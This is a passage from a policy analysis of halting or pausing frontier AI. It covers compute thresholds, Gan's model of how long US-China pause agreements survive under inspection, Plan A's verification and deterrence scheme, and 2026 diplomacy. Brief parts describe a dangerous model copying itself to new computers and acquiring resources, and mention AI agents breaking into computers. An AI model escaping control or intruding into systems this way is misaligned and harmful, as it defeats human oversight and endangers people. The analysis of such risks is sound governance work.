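Byrnes's argument from the brain suggests that a highly efficient method is possible, but gives little indication of when anyone will find it. He says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that existing simulations of it have no practical use. His estimate of the compute needed is also unusually low. By early 2023, 108 people had answered a related question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their median estimate was that a human-level system would need 3 × 10^17 operations a second five years after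 the first one appeared. Language models have also begun to solve open problems in mathematics since he wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, so his confidence that they will stall looks harder to justify.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Foom & Doom 1* expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card is enough to train superintelligence. If so, controls on large sites would cover this earlier danger and provide some warning, even if Byrnes is right about the eventual method. Byrnes answered a similar argument in 2023 by saying that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or university might find the method and develop it with the equipment it had.

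Controls on large sites are worth having if Byrnes is probably wrong. If he is right, they would be nearly useless, and no feasible amount of extra inspection would change that. A government worried about this possibility would do better to support safety research on brain-like designs, and to persuade the fairly small number of people working on them to be careful about what they publish.

### How governments could lose the option to restrict

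In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, greatly help somebody build a system that could, or be modified to do either. He describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to prevent such systems, sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
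|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Erosion of training limits | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | None | None |
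| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in the balance of power | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities, but the reasons behind the most pessimistic ones are convincing. Nobody can erase knowledge of a published method or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The political obstacles look less permanent, because a frightening accident could quickly change what voters and governments will accept.

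The pathways also make one another worse. Better algorithms allow people to do more with chips that governments have lost track of. When regulators respond by inspecting smaller clusters, foreign governments have more reason to refuse inspections.

If someone trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control inference as well as training, even if the owner never released it. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. Governments would therefore have to watch clusters near the bottom of the earlier table, however slowly algorithms improved.

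Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because training leaves copies on many machines and the developer may have kept one. Barnett regards verified deletion as an unsolved problem, so a rival could not be sure that the model was gone. If a dangerous model could also copy itself to new computers and acquire resources, governments might have to consider measures as extreme as shutting down the internet, and even these might fail.

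Fine-tuning can produce a smaller version of the same jump. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. If it could make an open-weight model dangerous, C₀ would be the compute needed for the fine-tuning alone. For a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent is 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about six months.

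Barnett argues that governments should act before they have clear evidence, because they may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. He recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing equipment to monitor what chips do, requiring developers to report on capabilities, and beginning talks with China. New chips could report their location and stop working if somebody disabled the reporting. Small users could rent computing power from large data centres, so fewer chips would end up outside those centres. These measures would not stop AI development, and he expects their costs today to be relatively small.

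### The cost of acting too early

Whether early action is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a government will later want to restrict AI, *q* the chance that waiting would make this impossible, *L* the loss if it could not, and *c* the cost of acting now. Early action is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

If *p* is one in five and *q* is one in four, a government should be willing to pay up to 5 per cent of the loss to keep its option open. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that early action works, but it shows why people who disagree about the danger might still agree on cheap preparations.

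A register of large clusters would easily pass this test if the possible loss was a catastrophe, since companies already know how many chips they own. Requiring small users to rent their chips would be a greater burden, because it would make universities and startups depend on a few cloud companies. Location reporting might also push foreign buyers towards chips from countries that did not require it.

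An immediate ban at 10^24 FLOP would have a far higher *c*. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice beneficial AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets, and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept some risk of authoritarian rule too, though they think the present course carries more. They support the treaty because they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who put the chance at one in a million might want the register but not the ban.

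Acting early can also make later restrictions harder to impose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critic, Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the connection between compute and danger changes so fast. If a government imposed a costly limit that missed dangerous models and caught harmless ones, voters might reject the next limit even if it was better designed.

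A pause on training could also create a problem known as a "compute overhang" if companies kept buying chips. If a developer's computing capacity tripled every year, it would be 27 times as large after a three-year pause, and the developer could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. Tracking new chips, as MIRI's draft treaty requires, would not by itself stop this growth. Byrnes describes an influential argument that an overhang would make AGI harder to govern and faster to disrupt the world, but he gives it little weight because he thinks there are already more than enough chips.

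The strongest reason for early action is that its mistakes are usually easier to correct than those of waiting. Nobody can take back a dangerous model after its release, whereas legislators can repeal a register, although officials may resist giving up their powers. This justifies spending some money and effort on preparations before the evidence is clear. It doesn't justify every restriction, because delaying medical progress also does irreversible harm to the people who needed it.

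Barnett's modest measures also leave most of the irreversible pathways open. Tracking chips and talking to China would not stop algorithms from improving, and a developer that reported its capabilities could still train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. Preparations could therefore shorten the time a government needs to act, but would not keep the option open indefinitely. To do that, a government would have to accept the much greater burden of slowing the research itself before it knew whether the danger was real.

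## Whether rival states could keep to a halt, and for how long

When one country restricts its own chips, laboratories or researchers, its rivals can continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, another developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the frontier.

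An agreement between rival states can last longer because none of them falls behind by stopping. But each state has to find out quickly if another has secretly resumed research, and be willing to pay for the inspections.

### How long one country could stop alone

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a halt involving a leading country and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances both through its own research and by learning from the leader. In the simplest version of his model,

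Follower's progress per month = r + k × G

where *r* is the progress from its own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries, and *k* is the share of that gap that learning closes each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less to learn. The number of months it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + kG ÷ r) ÷ k

Suppose the follower is 29.5 units behind and gains 1 unit a month from its own research and, at first, 3.9 from learning. It would need 12 months to catch up, rather than the six it would take at a steady 4.9 units a month, because the gain from learning shrinks as the gap closes.

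Gan uses a lag of six months, close to the measured lag of Chinese models, and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about AI. In his full model, where AI also speeds up research, learning provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. Nobody has measured that share directly.

On these assumptions, a leader can stop for up to a year without losing its lead. A country that only slows down can keep its lead for longer, provided it continues to put about 0.9 per cent of its compute into making models more capable. Slowing down can also increase the danger. One rule that Gan tested, a ceiling on monthly risk, raised the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent because it held the leader back late in development, and the follower drew level when both had very dangerous systems.

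### Gan's model of an agreement

In Grace's model of an AI race, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. Gan assumes harsher payoffs, with each country getting 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause and succeeds gets 3.2, while the one that kept pausing gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country therefore does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

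Inspections change this if they catch a cheat early enough for the other country to respond. Gan calls the time available the response window. For a secret advance by the follower, it is the time the follower needs to reach the halted leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they catch it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught goes back to the race and its payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

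m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring takes 27 × *m* from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. So *m* can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months long.

At the start of the pause, a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, with computing power doubling every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips to use and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and to 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

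The date moves a great deal when the inputs change.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
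| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer, and so more valuable to both countries. Both then have more reason to comply and will do more to check on each other. A fixed inspection standard does not help for long. Inspectors who promise to detect cheating within a year can keep that promise and still be too late after the first year, when the follower needs less than nine months to cheat successfully.

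### How much rests on assumed numbers

Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and that his monitoring cost is only illustrative. He assumes inspectors never raise a false alarm. He also sets the leader's window at 12 months, although the leader, too, could cheat with its growing stock of chips.

Cooperation can fail when the risk of catastrophe is too high as well as when it is too low. The payoffs above assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race. When Gan used the much higher risks from his simulation, the leader was at first too afraid of a race to restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to do so was not credible. Cooperation became possible only after six months of safety research and failed again after about ten months. In a version with a 28 per cent risk, a pause was worth so little that cooperation ended almost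 immediately.

Another assumption is that being overtaken is a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI better than human scientists in every field. The follower would benefit from cheating only if a temporary lead were useful, for example in a military crisis.

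Gan's standard for deterrence is also far too weak for a ban on superintelligence. It requires only that cheating not be worthwhile on average, and inspections that just meet it miss 68 per cent of attempts. Cutting that share to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would require a discovery rate of 0.25 a month, about four and a half times the rate either country would pay for in his example. Governments might pay much more, but only if they believed that superintelligence could cause extinction.

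The exact months therefore have little value as forecasts. The mechanism is more persuasive because it depends only on a growing stock of chips and a rival that could use them in forbidden ways.

### If chip production stopped as well

Gan's window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows during the pause. If the countries also froze their stocks of chips, the window would stay the same length. It would also start a little longer, since just halving the growth of that capacity raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. An agreement worth keeping in the first month would then still be worth keeping in the fiftieth, as long as nothing else changed.

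Better methods would probably change this result. Gan's fourfold annual growth in computing power is not much faster than algorithmic progress, which common estimates put at threefold a year or more. If better methods had the same effect as more research compute, a freeze on chips alone would delay the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to about month 24. If research restrictions also held the improvement in methods to 1.3-fold a year, cooperation would last roughly eight years. A long agreement would therefore need limits on research as well as on chips.

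### Plan A

The most detailed programme for a long joint pause is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known as Plan A. It is a recommendation in the form of a story, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A's six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Companies keep training models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In 2035 the governments stop at AI as capable as the best human experts, use it to work on safety, and allow further progress in 2040.

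Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks the countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The missing 1.5 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would be 225,000, about 28 times as many as a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

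The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with the missing chips would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But its staff say in *Additional research for Plan A* that they had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Gan's figure of 12 months assumes that the cheating state secretly uses its whole national programme, which helps explain why it is so much shorter than that decade. In his model the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so 1.5 per cent of the chips would give about 12 per cent of the speed. At that speed, the simple formula above gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12. Reaching superintelligence from there would take longer still. A government could instead expel the inspectors and use all its chips, but its rival would know at once.

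A five-year pause is much longer than any period in Gan's table. Even the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring comes from a planned pause of only three years. At that point, too little time is left for cheating to succeed before the scheduled restart. His catch-up times suggest that in a longer pause, cooperation would fail after about three years.

One advantage of Plan A over Gan's example is that its chip stock grows much more slowly during the pause, by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2 a year instead of 4. Growth in the middle of that range would roughly triple Gan's 18.9 months, to nearly five years.

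But Plan A also pauses at a far more dangerous level of AI capability. In Gan's model, AI at that level makes research ten times as fast as it is at the start of his example, so a state that cheated would catch up much sooner. Plan A also narrows China's disadvantage in chips and methods, and nearly equal rivals have less time to react. The pause would probably not survive without cheap, fast monitoring, and nobody has yet shown that such monitoring works against a determined state.

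Plan A ends its pause after five years partly because its supporters expect a longer agreement to collapse. If researchers had not solved the safety problem by 2040, the governments would have to choose between restarting anyway and relying on an agreement that was becoming harder to enforce.

### The coalition in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as safety research needs, potentially for decades. The United States and China would govern the coalition through its Executive Council, which could later admit other states with influence over AI development. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the limits on training and research, and American and Chinese intelligence services would gather their own evidence, since neither country would rely on an international agency alone.

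Other countries would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if they joined. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project, which could mean a cyberattack, the seizure of chips in transit or, in the worst case, a military strike.

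These measures are strong enough to stop most countries, since few could replace their chips or withstand joint pressure from the United States and China. They would work much less well against those two powers themselves. The United States could not sanction China into compliance without great harm to itself, and an attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Each would comply mainly because it preferred the halt to a race, so the strength of the agreement depends on their shared fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

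### What nuclear inspections achieved

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. The START treaties added visits to bomber, submarine and missile bases. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

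Inspectors of AI sites could copy much of how missiles are inspected, because chips are also objects that they can count and seal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted.

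According to Gan, American officials preparing for START in 1989 treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready as separate tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn either into a bomb. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs far more work. An AI treaty could similarly require more frequent inspections as stocks of chips grew.

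A halt on AI would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons in two respects. First, inspectors could tolerate small errors with missiles, because a few hidden ones would not have decided a war between countries that already had thousands, whereas a single successful superintelligence project might be decisive. Second, nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, while a data centre operator could delete a forbidden model within minutes, though copies might survive elsewhere.

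Inspectors have a poor record at undeclared and military sites. Iraq pursued nuclear weapons in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared facilities, and the full extent of the work emerged only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA later gained wider powers, but only in states that accepted them. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a dispute over access to a suspicious site could last up to 24 days. Inspectors may still be able to find traces of uranium after that long, but an AI developer would have plenty of time to move its chips.

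Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A full list of a rival's data centres would also be a list of targets, and inspectors at a military site might learn what its AI systems were for. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this danger, so his figure of 18.9 months may be too optimistic.

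An agreement can collapse even when inspections work. The Iran deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, little more than two years after the deal took effect. Arms control between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 because of the conflict over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A pause on AI would have to survive several American elections and probably a change of leader in China.

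### The danger of enforcement

A false belief that a rival is cheating could destroy an agreement, as the Soviet biological programme suggests. The risk grows as governments have less time to check an alarm before they must respond.

Plan A relies on an unusually drastic threat. American data centres would move to places such as Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. Chinese data centres would move to places such as Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If either country broke the agreement, the other would withhold its messages and destroy the violator's chips.

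Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, doubts in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that anyone would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Here, fear of retaliation would discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If China destroyed American data centres to punish cheating, the United States would destroy Chinese ones, and China would suffer enormous losses.

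China might also end up further behind. Before the destruction, the United States would have less than twice China's computing power. But Plan A lets each country keep its older chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would have about ten times as many of these.

If China destroyed only data centres, the United States might soon recover, so China would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them. By the 2030s of the scenario, these factories and robots would make up much of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to relax export controls, and expects far stronger resistance to destroying whole industries. It adds that a third power, such as Europe, would complicate the threat, because the United States might then need China's help to stop a European project.

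One of Forethought's suggested fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a software error, or a rival who forged the evidence, could then start a war.

### Chips and ideas stored up for a sudden jump

Plan A would create an especially large compute overhang, the extra capacity that builds up during a pause. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled inside a city while a fire burns at the gates.

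In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be roughly 600 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could finish in less than a day.

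Ideas would also accumulate, because Plan A requires companies to publish new methods while regulators decide which are too dangerous to use. A government that left the agreement could apply all the forbidden methods at once. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try the same, and each might rush for fear that another would be first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the pause. If unrestricted development were almost certain to end in catastrophe, a faster catastrophe later would be little worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the pause could create a new danger. Byrnes replies to the general argument by saying that there are already more than enough chips, which would make the extra ones less important.

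A better reply is that safety research accumulates as well. In Gan's simulation, a two-year joint pause with safety research cut the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent, even though chips kept piling up. That figure assumes that the first country to develop advanced AI somehow ends the danger from the other. If the second country carries on, the pause achieves much less, and the chance of catastrophe is 79 per cent. Gan does not model a breakdown of the pause in which both countries race with the chips they have saved up.

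Governments could avoid much of the jump by freezing chip production and letting methods improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way because it is easier to reverse. Governments can easily add chips later, but none will want to destroy chips and factories that have become extremely valuable.

A freeze also has drawbacks. Methods leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do. Each hidden chip would also matter more, because there would be fewer legal chips to outmatch it. Forethought thinks progress through better methods may be less safe, because it could favour smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

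### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has proposed a halt. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese State Council calls it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording (*US-China AI hotline?*, Mint).

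In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described somewhat wider aims. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him as expecting the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could give their experts some practice in working together, but it would not limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. This principle would be hard to reconcile with automatic strikes on data centres. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*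 (2026) reports an agreement on minimum safety rules but gives no terms, and no official text confirms it.

On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his name for AI in general. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes him as saying that his government would not allow it. He admitted that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. A bilateral deal with China would not strictly contradict this position, but a global coalition like the one in the MIRI draft would.

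China's government is friendlier to international rules, though not to a halt. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has promoted open-source AI, offered to help developing countries build their own systems and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Spreading capable models would make a later halt harder to enforce.

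The United Nations cannot easily resolve these differences. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but neither can impose limits. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and Trump took the same position at the UN a year later. Either country could also veto a binding Security Council resolution against its AI programme.

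The United States and China continue to compete over chips. The United States tightened its export restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Four days before the meeting, it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. These countries could help enforce a halt, but they aim to secure their own supplies, and China is not among them.

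The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is the most practical result so far. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits now.

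Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects the channel to cover break-ins by AI agents into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Only state law currently requires American developers to report such incidents.
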